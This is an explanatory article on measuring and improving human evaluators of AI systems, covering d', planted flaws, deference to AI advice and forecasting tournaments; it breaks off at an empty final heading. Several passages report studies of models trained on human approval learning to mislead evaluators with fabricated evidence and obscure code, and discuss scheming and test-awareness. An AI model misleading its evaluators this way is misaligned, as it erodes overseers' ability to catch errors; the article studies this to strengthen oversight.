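# How far human evaluators can be improved to keep pace with stronger AI

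## What human evaluators do and why they fall behind

Human evaluation of AI means having people judge whether an AI system's output or behaviour is correct, good or safe. Developers train models on people's ratings, have engineers review the code that models write, and ask researchers whether a new model is safe enough to release. An evaluator is anyone who does one of these jobs. Evaluation is part of human oversight, which *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines as deliberate activity in which people monitor an AI system and intervene when its risks require it. The European Union's AI Act requires such oversight for high-risk systems. Whether oversight catches errors depends largely on how detectable the errors are and how able the overseers are. More capable systems tend to make errors that are harder to detect, so overseers must become more able to keep catching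 errors at the same rate.

### Three jobs

Evaluators' most common job is rating answers for training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), an evaluator reads a question and two answers and marks the better one. Engineers train a second model, the reward model, to imitate these choices, and then adjust the language model until its answers score well with the reward model. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, wrote in his 2022 essay *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* that about 50,000 comparisons were enough for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. A blind spot that the raters share can therefore affect far more answers than they rated.

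A second evaluator reviews a code change that an AI agent has submitted. The reviewer reads it, runs the existing tests, perhaps writes a few more, and accepts or rejects it. Agents on long tasks take far more steps than anyone can approve one by one, so *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends human decisions at defined points, chosen by how risky and reversible each action is.

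The hardest job is judging a research result or a claim that a model is safe. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, 2026) describes the end product of safety research as an estimate of the probability that the next model is not scheming, or pursuing a hidden objective. If ten papers each suggest that it is not, the evaluator has to decide whether experiments on small stand-in models carry over to the real one, and whether the papers are independent evidence. If all ten rest on the same unproven theory of how models behave, the true risk may be much higher than ten independent results would imply.

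Scoring any of these people requires a reference answer, meaning an independently established verdict. One way to get one is to plant a known error in an output and see who notices. *EduPanel* (2026), a study of an AI system that rates teaching videos, planted errors in the system's ratings and asked experts to check the ratings. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and rejected 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 29% of two-point errors and 55% of four-point errors.

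Passing a flawed output is a miss, and rejecting a sound one is a false alarm. Neither rate is very informative alone, since an evaluator can avoid all misses by rejecting everything. Sensitivity (d′) combines the two rates to measure how well an evaluator distinguishes flawed outputs from sound ones, separately from any tendency to accept or reject. For evaluators who give probabilities instead of verdicts, the usual measure is the Brier score, the squared error of the forecast. Lower scores are better, and the scale runs from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 2 depending on the version.

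### Three kinds of output

An evaluator's skill matters less for testable outputs, which a mechanical test can judge. A proof checker accepts or rejects a formal proof, a unit test runs a program on a known input and compares the result with the expected one, and an answer key settles a competition problem. In 2025 the AI researcher Jason Wei pointed out in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that such tests can be prepared in advance. Reading code for errors is tedious, but anyone with ample test cases can check a solution quickly. The evaluator still has to judge whether the tests cover everything that matters.

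Checkable outputs need a person to evaluate them, and a person with enough time can do it. Examples include the logic of a code change, the answer to a question about a long text, and whether an experiment supports its stated conclusion. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), calls research of this sort "normal science" and thinks people have a fairly good record of evaluating it. He attributes that record to constant contact with experiment and to formal methods such as mathematics.

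Judgment calls have neither support. Carlsmith's examples are philosophy, futurism and some political debate, where people mostly have to rely on thinking and have reached much less consensus. Bowkis and colleagues observe that people can easily tell whether a photograph contains a bus, even if they cannot say precisely why, so vagueness alone is not the problem. The problem arises when human judgment errs systematically and no early feedback corrects it. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that a luminiferous aether carried light, and gave up the idea only after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. A developer who releases a model because of a wrong safety assessment may not have eighteen years to discover the mistake, or a chance to try again.

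One piece of work often contains parts that can be tested, parts that a careful reader can check, and parts that require judgment. In code for an experiment on whether a model schemes, tests show that the code runs, and a careful reader can establish that the statistics are right, but whether the experiment measures scheming at all is a judgment call. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that names the file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model that it is being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to do that, so a reviewer would be unlikely to look for it. Work can also move between these categories. Preparation can make a checkable output testable, while the more elaborate outputs of more capable systems leave more to judgment.

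### Whether checking is easier than producing

If checking were as hard as producing, people could not supervise systems that outperform them. Leike's essay makes the case that it is usually much easier. Most computer scientists believe that there are many problems whose solutions are quick to check and slow to find. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, and shoppers can compare phones they could not build. His best example is peer review at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. A paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write and four reviews take about 12 hours together, yet separate committees agree on acceptance or rejection 77% of the time. The reviewing hours come to about 1.2% of the writing hours. (This fraction is the checking ratio, provided that the checking reaches a set reliability, which peer review does not promise.)

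The agreement figure is less impressive than it looks, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree on 62.5% of them. Shared prejudices would also raise agreement without making the decisions right. However, Leike reports 94% agreement on accepting the highest-rated papers, which suggests that reviewers recognise very good work better than they distinguish between middling papers.

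He also lists exceptions. Writing your own signature is easier than telling whether a squiggle is yours. If a reviewer can't safely run code before approving it, rewriting it from scratch might be easier than finding a flaw someone has hidden in it. Wei adds cases where checking takes far longer than producing. For example, anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a sentence, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years.

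Researchers disagree about how typical these exceptions are. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth attributes much of his disagreement with Paul Christiano, a pioneer of RLHF, to this question, with Christiano holding that verification is generally easy. One objection in the discussion of the post is that this optimism comes from thinking about NP, roughly the class of problems whose solutions are by definition quick to check. The objection seems right, but optimists can reply that an evaluator doesn't have to judge every possible output. She can send back whatever she can't follow and ask for a clearer version, though this means rejecting some good outputs.

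The reply works well against unintentional confusion but less well in three situations that people evaluating AI meet all the time. First, one bad step in a long argument can invalidate the conclusion, so the evaluator has to check every step, although a colleague who has already found the flaw could show it to her in a minute. Second, omissions are even harder to catch because nothing on the page reveals them. To notice that an experiment is missing, the evaluator must know which experiments the claim needed, and working that out means doing a good part of the research herself. Third, some outputs come from a process that rewards pleasing the evaluator. Training on human approval removes the errors that people catch and leaves those they overlook, even when nobody intends to deceive. Evaluators overlook more errors when they judge by appearances, and those in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025)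 relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations.

Carlsmith adds a reason why experience with human colleagues may mislead evaluators. People who review a colleague's work usually also know something about the colleague, above all that he is trying to get it right. That knowledge makes up for much that the review itself would miss. Evaluators have less evidence about an AI system's aims, so they have to rely more on scrutinizing its output.

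### An experiment on misled evaluators

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known attempt to measure the effect of training models on human approval. People judged the outputs of two small language models before and after RLHF. The reading comprehension evaluators were 35 freelancers hired through Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. Each saw a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), a question with two possible answers, and the model's choice with an argument for it. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right. For programming, ten computer science and engineering students had ten minutes to judge each program and could write and run their own tests. Each task used 250 questions, and evaluators earned more for correct verdicts.

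After training, evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the outputs, although the models had hardly become more accurate. The misses, which the paper terms false positives, rose steeply:

| Task and source of the training signal | All wrong verdicts, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs approved, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model built for this task | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
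| Reading, reward model built on general user preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In the first row, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance, even though the programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests. The models' arguments had become more consistent and their invented evidence more convincing. The wrong programs had also become harder to read, so the evaluators had to rely on their own tests, and some of these programs passed every test.

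These results need a large qualification. In 2026 Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the training had cut the stories so short that 86 to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough to determine the answer. The reward model was not given the story at all, so the training could teach a model to sound right but not to be right. When they supplied the full text and switched to a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training and the apparent cheating disappeared. They tested only one of the three set-ups this way and did not repeat the human study. They do not dispute that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

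So the experiment gives little evidence about how often ordinary training produces misleading models. It is still useful as a measurement of human evaluators. Its 45 evaluators were reasonably qualified but short of time, and they approved between 48% and 70% of the fluent wrong answers they saw, depending on the set-up.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that RLHF raised the share of answers with a top satisfaction rating to over 80%, but also made empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (true statements that mislead) more frequent. The study measured how often such language appeared, not how often it deceived evaluators. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) is the better source on how well people judge recent systems. It reports 35,613 judgments from 416 paid raters on 3,957 safety-related questions. Panels of three raters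 working without AI were right on 62.5% of the questions, and the AI model Sonnet was right on 65.3%. Where Sonnet was wrong, the panels were right only 36.7% of the time. The researchers deliberately chose material that models find difficult, so the scores do not describe everyday work.

### Why study evaluators without AI help

Many researchers would say that improving human evaluators is the wrong approach. Shi and colleagues write that the human at the end of the chain "is fast becoming the weak link". Bowkis and colleagues expect careful selection and training of judges, better interfaces and structured deliberation all to fall short because human judgment is fundamentally limited. They look instead to scalable oversight, which uses AI to extend what human judges can evaluate, for instance by breaking a hard question into easier ones or having two AI systems debate it. In 2022, Leike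 was encouraged by a model whose critiques helped people find 50% more flaws.

The pessimists may well be right about judgment calls, but Bowkis and colleagues do not measure how far selection and training can go before they fall short. Their preferred methods also depend on people. They acknowledge that existing schemes assume a person can judge each of the smaller questions correctly, and that some of those questions will stay hard. Carlsmith doubts the schemes too, because a large team of average crowd workers probably could not evaluate new work in string theory, however finely the task was divided and however many AI debates they heard. His example suggests both that AI help has limits and that it matters who the evaluators are.

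Unaided evaluation means evaluation without help from an AI system, though evaluators may still use ordinary software, reference works and proof checkers. One reason to study it is that someone has to judge any AI assistant used in evaluation, and it isn't clear that people do this well. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), a helpful track record made an AI adviser more persuasive, but the same record did not make human advisers more persuasive. People may therefore find wrong advice hardest to resist when it comes from an assistant that is usually right.

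The other reason is that nobody can tell what assistance is worth without knowing what people do alone. Shi and colleagues tried two forms of it. In one, raters saw three candidate answers from the model with a short reason for each, and panel accuracy slipped from 62.5% to 61.7%. In the other, the model split the question into parts and filled in those it was confident about, and accuracy rose to 64.5%, which looks like a modest success. But on the questions that the assisting model got wrong, the panels' accuracy fell from about 36% to about 21% under both methods. The helpers had made people more accurate where the model was already right, and worse at correcting it. (The comparison was not a randomised experiment, so other differences between the conditions may have contributed.)

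Losing those corrections matters because people and models still fail on different questions. Error correlation, often written ρ, measures how strongly evaluators tend to go wrong on the same items, and a second opinion is more useful when the correlation is low. It was 0.41 between humans and models, against 0.60 between two AI models, Sonnet and Gemini. Someone who could always pick the right source, human or Sonnet, would have scored 78%. None of the methods that Shi and colleagues tried consistently came near that score.

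Unaided evaluators are therefore worth improving even for a developer who intends to give them AI help later. A developer can hire better people, train them and give them more time, but each of these steps mostly produces a one-time gain, while AI systems keep improving. Their progress is often measured by time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of expert work, that a system completes half the time. The doubling time is the number of months the best systems take to double that length. If better evaluators could reliably judge work twice as long as before, they would offset one doubling time of progress, after which the gap would return to its earlier size. The question is how many months of progress all the known ways of improving evaluators could offset together.

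## Measuring how good an evaluator is

A team needs to score its evaluators to find out whether training, extra time or a second reviewer improves them. AI developers can borrow a method from radiology clinics and airports, whose staff also search for rare faults in mostly sound material. The team hides items with reference answers among real work, measures the rates of misses and false alarms, and converts the two rates into d′. It repeats the exercise when the AI system changes.

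### Building the test and hiding it

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe describe a good way to test evaluators in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013). They chose 100 mammograms whose correct reading had since become clear. Fifty showed cancer, and fifty came from women who had no sign of cancer for at least two more years. Radiologists had originally passed some of the cancer scans as normal, and the tumours were found only on scans taken a year or two later. An AI developer can collect similar missed cases by saving every output that passed review and later proved wrong.

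The researchers added the cases to a hospital's normal workload over nine months, under invented names. This raised the share of cancers only from about 0.3% to about 1%, and none of the 14 radiologists, who had all agreed to take part, reported recognising a planted case. A radiologist who tried to file an abnormal report was told at that point that the patient wasn't real. Software teams also need a safeguard that keeps a planted bug out of the live product if a reviewer approves it.

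Airports run such a test continuously. In the Threat Image Projection system, described by Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026), a computer adds a fake gun or explosive to the X-ray of a real bag and immediately tells the screener whether she spotted it. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard have to retrain.

When real work hasn't supplied enough known errors, someone has to create them. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides five datasets of long worked answers, some sound and some flawed, on subjects including surgery, programming and Lojban, a constructed language. Some of the flaws are mistakes that language models made on hard medical questions. In other datasets, experts wrote the flawed answers, or models inserted errors and people checked the results. Most of the flawed answers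 come with an expert's explanation of what is wrong.

That account allows a stricter test, in which the evaluator has to name the error as well as reject the answer. The one clinician who tried this on the medical set named the right error in 34% of the flawed answers, while the best AI model did so in 80%. Expert programmers explained the fault in 60% of flawed arguments about code, but in only 26% of those that had reached the right verdict for the wrong reasons. The experts often disagreed about these, so some of the items may be unclear. A yes-or-no test would not show that an evaluator had failed to identify the error. This weakness matters most for research, where a badly designed experiment can support a conclusion that happens to be true.

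### Computing d′

The radiologists in the hospital missed 30% of the planted cancers, so they caught 70%, and they wrongly flagged 20% of the healthy cases. The formula is

d′ = z(share of flawed items caught) − z(share of sound items wrongly flagged)

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. 70% of the curve lies below 0.524 and 20% lies below −0.842, so d′ is 0.524 + 0.842, or about 1.37. In most spreadsheets the function NORM.S.INV does the conversion.

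The formula assumes that every output makes the evaluator suspicious to some degree. Flawed outputs arouse more suspicion on average, but the bell curves for flawed and sound outputs overlap, and d′ is the distance between their peaks in standard deviations. The evaluator flags everything above some cut-off. If she lowers the cut-off, she catches more flaws and raises more false alarms, but d′ stays the same. An evaluator who can't tell flawed outputs from sound ones has a d′ of 0.

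An experiment in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025) shows why it is worth separating the two. The researchers falsely told some untrained volunteers that they were missing about 40% of the cancers in a set of mammograms, when most people missed 20%. These volunteers then missed fewer cancers than a group given no feedback, but they also raised more false alarms, and d′ did not differ significantly between the groups. Someone who counted only misses would have concluded that the false feedback had made the volunteers better at the task.

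d′ depends on the items as much as on the person, so only scores on comparable items can be compared. Small tests also give very rough scores. With 50 flawed and 50 sound items, the 95% interval around a d′ of 1.37 runs from about 0.8 to 1.9, and halving its width takes four times as many items. Evans and colleagues pooled the results of all 14 radiologists, who saw about eight test cases each. Pooling gives a usable score for a team but not for any one member. If an evaluator catches every flaw, the formula gives infinity, and the usual fix is to add half an item to each count and one to each total.

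*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that doctors use "sensitivity" to mean the share of cases caught, not d′.

An evaluator's score goes out of date as AI systems change. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, for example, evaluators missed far more flaws after the model was trained. A team should therefore draw new test items from each new system. It should also keep some of the old items so that it can tell whether a lower score means that the evaluators have got worse or that the flaws have become harder to find.

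### What a flag is worth

Suppose an evaluator with these error rates reviews 1,000 real outputs, of which 2% are flawed.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Sound | 196 | 784 | 980 |
| Total | 210 | 790 | 1,000 |

Only 14 of her 210 flags, about 7%, are right. If half the outputs had been flawed, 78% of her flags would have been right with the same d′. So an evaluator can look reliable in a test where many outputs are flawed, yet raise mostly false alarms in real work where few are.

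Her review is still useful, since it cuts the share of flawed outputs among those that pass from 2% to 0.8%. But someone has to recheck the 210 outputs she flags, and colleagues may stop taking her flags seriously after a dozen false alarms in a row. For half of her flags to be right while she still caught 70% of the flaws, she would have to wrongly flag about 1.4% of sound outputs instead of 20%. That would take a d′ of about 2.7, twice her current d′. A quick second check on everything she flags is probably easier to arrange.

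### Estimating the flaws that nobody found

Planted flaws measure the evaluator, but they don't show how many real flaws remain in a particular piece of work. A new research result may have no reference answer. Two reviewers who work separately can still roughly estimate the number of flaws by comparing how many each finds with how many they both find. Ecologists use this method, called capture and recapture, to count fish by marking and releasing one catch, then checking how many fish in a second catch are marked.

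Say one reviewer finds 12 flaws in a program and another finds 10, with 6 on both lists. The second reviewer found 6 of the first one's 12, which is half. If she also found half of all the flaws, there are 20 in total (12 × 10 ÷ 6). Together they have found 16, so about 4 are still hidden.

The formula assumes that she is as likely to find the flaws her colleague missed as the ones he found. This is usually false, because some flaws are hard for everyone to find. Suppose a program has 20 obvious flaws, each of which either reviewer has an 80% chance of finding, and 20 subtle ones, for which the chance is 20%. On average, each reviewer finds 20 flaws, and about 14 appear on both lists. The formula then gives a total of 29, which implies that about 3 are still hidden, when the true number is about 14. The formula also leaves out any flaws that neither reviewer could notice.

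So the estimate is best treated as a minimum, and the more correlated the reviewers' errors are, the further it falls below the true total. Correlated errors are also the main difficulty in building evaluator teams. The estimate can be too high if the reviewers divide the work between them, or if someone counts false alarms as flaws. It is also unstable with numbers this small, since a seventh shared flaw would have lowered the total from 20 to 17.

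### Rare flaws are easier to miss

Evaluators can miss flaws because flaws are rare in real work. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search cluttered images for tools. Kunar and colleagues report that people missed 7% of the targets when 50% of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. It appears to be even stronger for extremely rare targets. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a baggage-screening game in which players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

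Experts show the effect too. Nine months after their hospital test, Evans and colleagues had six of the radiologists read the same 100 mammograms in one session, in which half the cases were cancers. They missed 12% of the cancers, versus 30% in the clinic, and their false alarms rose from 20% to 27%, a difference that could be chance. All six found seven of the fifteen cancers that had been missed in the clinic. The two settings differed in other ways too, but the radiologists presumably cared more about the patients in the clinic, whom they believed to be real.

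When targets are rare, people seem to give up searching sooner and become less willing to say that a target is there. Kunar and colleagues write that d′ stays about the same and only the cut-off moves. The radiologists' figures give a d′ of about 1.8 in the session and 1.4 in the clinic, so they may also have been worse at telling the cases apart in the clinic, though 50 cancers are too few to be sure.

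A test in which half the items are flawed, as in several of the *FindTheFlaws* datasets, will therefore probably overstate how well evaluators perform at work. It is unclear by how much, because all these experiments involve looking for things in pictures, which is different from following an argument. Still, a reviewer who has just approved two hundred sound code changes has much the same reasons to stop looking early.

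The effect is also hard to correct. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they raised false alarms. Becker and colleagues had more success by scattering planted targets through the task and telling students after each one whether they had found it. Students found more of the real targets and raised hardly any false alarms. But when students were looking for both a T and an O, and every planted target was a T, they got no better at finding the O.

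If a team measures its reviewers by repeatedly planting the same kind of bug, they will get better at finding that bug and their scores will rise, but they may still miss other kinds as often as before. It is safer to plant flaws sparingly, vary them, and reserve some kinds for occasional tests without feedback. Planting flaws may also be no better than adding a second reader for helping reviewers catch more flaws. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found no gain in the share of cancers caught compared with having two people screen each case.

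### Easy flaws and empty agreement

Planted flaws may also be easier to find than real ones. *FindTheFlaws* acknowledges that its planted flaws are partly artificial and may differ from those a deceptive model would produce. Whoever plants the flaws also strongly influences the score, since large errors are easier to catch than small ones, as in *EduPanel*. Real errors that earlier reviewers missed are likely to be harder to find than average. A team that tests its evaluators on both kinds can expect the true catch rate to lie between the two scores.

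Teams without reference answers often use agreement between evaluators instead, because it is easy to compute. But evaluators can agree because they all deferred to the same source. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 professional analysts to work through a dataset with an AI agent and recommend a policy. Each of four analytical decisions had two defensible options, and a coin flip determined which one the agent would favour. The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. Two analysts whose agents favoured the same options would therefore agree at least three-quarters of the time, regardless of the options' merits.

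Randomising the recommendation revealed this, and the method works even when no reference answer exists. Asking the analysts would not have revealed it, because when they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments and only 15% mentioned the agent at all.

### Evaluators who expect the system to be right

*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), by the same team as *FindTheFlaws*, studied what happens when evaluators know that a system is usually right. In the study, presented at the AI conference AAAI, 106 British freelancers each answered 48 questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban over several weeks. Each question had two possible answers, and participants first gave a probability for each. They then saw the answer and argument of GPT-4, an AI model from 2023, which they knew to be "correct most of the time, but not all of the time".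 After researching the question online for about 20 minutes, without using AI, they gave a final probability. Half also received a list of points to investigate, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

The group without the list was right 74% of the time and the group with it 73%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Since the model was right on 75% of the questions, participants would have done at least as well by accepting every answer. After their research, participants were more confident in the model's answer, even when it was wrong. Many took the absence of contradicting evidence as support. One wrote that the "only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct". The list may have failed because it was mediocre. For the questions the model got wrong, experts thought only 39% of the list's points would lead a layperson towards the right answer.

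The participants' confidence rose less when the model was wrong, which suggests they had some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Someone who rejected 10% of the right answers and 26% of the wrong ones would also score 74%. Her d′ of 0.64 shows some skill, but the right answers she wrongly rejects cancel out the wrong ones she catches, because right answers are three times as common. The percentage of correct verdicts doesn't show this skill, and it means little unless it is compared with the score for always deferring to the model.

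That comparison also casts doubt on an influential earlier result. In 2022 Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic found that people talking to a language model answered hard questions better than either the people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reexamined the transcripts. On the general knowledge questions, conversations that ended in a right answer were shorter, averaging 4.5 human turns against 5.6 for the rest, and people did best when they did not consult the model. This suggests that they answered when they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the model's. As long as people know some things the model doesn't, they can use that strategy to do better than either would alone, without checking the model's claims.

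The evidence for this interpretation is indirect, since harder questions would also lead to longer conversations and more errors. The pattern was also absent from a second task, in which participants answered questions about a story they didn't have time to finish. But in the researchers' pilot study, which used questions that few participants could answer unaided, the advantage disappeared. People who chatted with a model were right 69% of the time, while the model alone was right 75% of the time.

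Wrong advice can also stop evaluators from admitting that they don't know. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, gave 3,132 people difficult questions and made sure the AI's advice was wrong. People with access to the advice hardly ever declined to answer. They were right about a third as often as people without it, and nearly twice as confident. Rewarding accuracy and penalising errors helped somewhat. A test of evaluators should therefore offer "I can't tell" as a verdict and record how often they use it, because an evaluator who never uses it may be guessing.

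Even a label can change the result. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026), 1,339 Greek teachers each saw a pupil's exercise with a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. A list showed which of the five answers were correct, so the fair mark was easy to work out. It was 8 for some teachers, making the proposal too harsh, and 2 for others, making it too lenient. The researchers randomly attributed the proposed mark to either a colleague or an AI grader.

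When the proposed mark was too harsh, teachers' final marks were about 1.4 points from the fair mark if they thought the proposal came from a colleague and about 1.6 if they thought it came from an AI. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, this distance was 22% larger with the AI label. When the proposed mark was too lenient, the label made no significant difference. Teachers who thought the grader competent were the most inclined to leave its harsh mark unchanged, but they gave that opinion after marking, so it may be a justification rather than a cause. The label's effect was small compared with the errors teachers made under either label, on a task that required little more than counting.

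People can also defer too little. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports a fact-checking experiment in which people gave AI predictions too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgment, though they also made less effort when the AI was confident. A team can't know in advance whether its own evaluators defer too much or too little, but it can find out by giving them the same planted flaws under both labels. For every other purpose, it should label test items exactly as it labels real work.

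## What forecasting tournaments show about improving judgment

Once a team can score its evaluators, it can test what makes them better. The largest randomised test of ways to improve human judgment was the Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock. From 2011 to 2015, the project asked thousands of volunteers to predict world events and randomly assigned them to different training and working conditions. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, funded it, hoping to get better forecasts from its own analysts.

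An evaluator who estimates the probability that a model is safe to release is also making a forecast. The tournament volunteers had a big advantage over her because they usually found out within months whether they had been right.

### The tournament and its scores

IARPA ran a competition in which five teams and a control group gave probabilities for hundreds of questions (Kokotajlo, 2019, *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*). *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the winning team's first two years. The team's volunteers needed a bachelor's degree and had to take about two hours of tests. They chose among 199 questions, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 2012. Questions stayed open for an average of 102 days, and volunteers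 could revise their forecasts until a question closed. Their pay did not depend on accuracy, but leaderboards showed who was doing well.

The project used the original version of the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors over all possible outcomes and runs from 0 (certain and right) to 2 (certain and wrong). Suppose someone gives an event a 90% chance, and so a 10% chance of not happening. If it happens, she scores (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02. If it doesn't, she scores (0.9 − 0)² + (0.1 − 1)² = 1.62. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.5 on every yes-or-no question. Someone who is always 80% sure, and right 80% of the time, averages 0.32.

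In the first year the researchers randomly assigned people to receive no training, training in probability, or training in imagining scenarios. They also randomly assigned people to work alone, to work alone but see how other people's forecasts were distributed, or to join online teams of up to 25 who could argue and share news. Others traded in prediction markets, where people bet on events and the prices serve as forecasts. In the second year the researchers kept the probability training and the teams, which had worked best, and compared them with no training and working alone.

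### Training that takes under an hour

The first year's training took about 45 minutes, and later versions were meant to take no more than an hour. The main lesson was to begin with a comparison class, a set of similar past cases, and ask how often the event happened in them. Forecasters then learned to average several estimates, use statistical models where these existed, revise forecasts as news arrived, and watch for habits such as overconfidence and looking only for confirming evidence. Later versions added advice on politics, such as finding out what the powerful people in a dispute want.

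*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang et al., 2016) covers all four years of the training. The table gives the average Brier scores of people who worked alone. The training was the probability training in the first year and the combined course after that.

| Year | Untrained | Trained | Reported improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 10% |
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 12% |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 6% |
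| 4 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 7% |

One sentence in the paper appears to contradict the last row, almost certainly because it swaps the trained and untrained groups. It gives the better fourth-year score to 102 untrained people and the worse one to 131 trained people, which would mean that training did harm. The paper's summary table and a further table that separates newcomers from veterans both have the groups the other way round, and the text then describes the result as a 7% improvement.

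A more serious doubt is that Chang and colleagues counted only people who had forecast on more than 30 questions. In the first year that left 152 untrained and 119 trained people, although the groups had averaged 177 at the start. If the less committed trainees dropped out, the results would overstate the benefit of training. But in the second year the two groups were almost the same size, at 194 and 205, and the improvement was the largest of the four years. Mellers and colleagues also found a benefit without this cut-off. The effect is probably real, and the training takes less than an hour.

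It is less clear which part of the course improved accuracy. In the fourth year, trained forecasters ticked boxes to show which principles they had used. Forecasts that relied on comparison classes were more accurate than the rest, and the political advice made no detectable difference. But the forecasters chose when to use each principle, and comparison classes may be easier to find for easier questions.

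Experience alone did not help. In the third year, untrained veterans scored 0.36 and untrained newcomers 0.33 (lower is better), even though the veterans had seen their scores on dozens of questions. A team therefore may not be able to rely on practice alone to improve its evaluators.

### What was randomised and what was selected

After the first year, the project took the five best performers from each of its 12 conditions, about the top 2%, and called them superforecasters. In the second year, these 60 people worked in five elite teams of 12. Mellers and colleagues give the following Brier scores for that year, on questions that stayed open for at least a month.

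| Group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained individuals | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Trained individuals | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Untrained teams | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Trained teams | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

In the middle weeks, the superforecasters' score was half that of untrained individuals, 0.19 against 0.39 (lower is better). On yes-or-no questions, someone who was always 73% sure and right 73% of the time would average 0.39, and someone who was always 89% sure and right 89% of the time would average 0.19. The superforecasters were also about as accurate in a question's first week as untrained individuals were in its last.

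Only part of the difference came from methods that any organisation could apply to its existing staff. The randomised treatments, training and teamwork, account for the fall from 0.39 to 0.28, a little over half of the total. Most of that came from teamwork, which took trained people from 0.36 to 0.28. The team treatment also taught members to explain their forecasts and criticise each other's constructively. Seeing other people's forecasts without working in a team helped less. In the middle weeks of first-year questions, trained people scored 0.36 alone, 0.34 when they could see the crowd's forecasts and 0.30 in teams.

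Even these differences are approximate. People picked their own questions, so some of the gap between groups could reflect easier questions. The main tests adjust for this by comparing people who answered the same question, and training and teamwork both still helped. Some of the "untrained" people in the second year had taken the scenario course in the first, which would make training look less effective than it is.

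No experiment shows what caused the remaining fall from 0.28 to 0.19. The superforecasters had proved their ability, but they also had able teammates, a flattering title and unusual dedication. They made 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 in ordinary teams. The project could not separate these causes because it promoted all its best forecasters and left none working alone or in ordinary teams for comparison.

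Some of their advantage was certainly skill. The researchers picked them on first-year results and scored them on new questions in the second year. If they had merely been lucky, they would have fallen back towards the average, but as a group they did not. Frequently revising their forecasts can't fully explain the advantage either, because they were already well ahead in the first week, when there was little news to respond to.

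Splitting the Brier score into parts shows which skills improved. Calibration is whether events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Resolution is how well a forecaster separates events that will happen from those that won't. Training, teamwork and elite teams improved both, but the superforecasters owed their lead largely to resolution. For an evaluator, resolution is more like d′, while poor calibration is more like a badly placed cut-off, which is easier to correct.

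A question from the first year shows why nobody should judge a forecaster on one result. Forecasters had to estimate the chance of a lethal confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea by the end of 2011. Good forecasters began at about 20%, the usual rate for such events over four months, and lowered their estimates as time passed. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44, worse than the 1.31 of untrained individuals, although their reasoning had been sensible.

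### How to recognise a good forecaster

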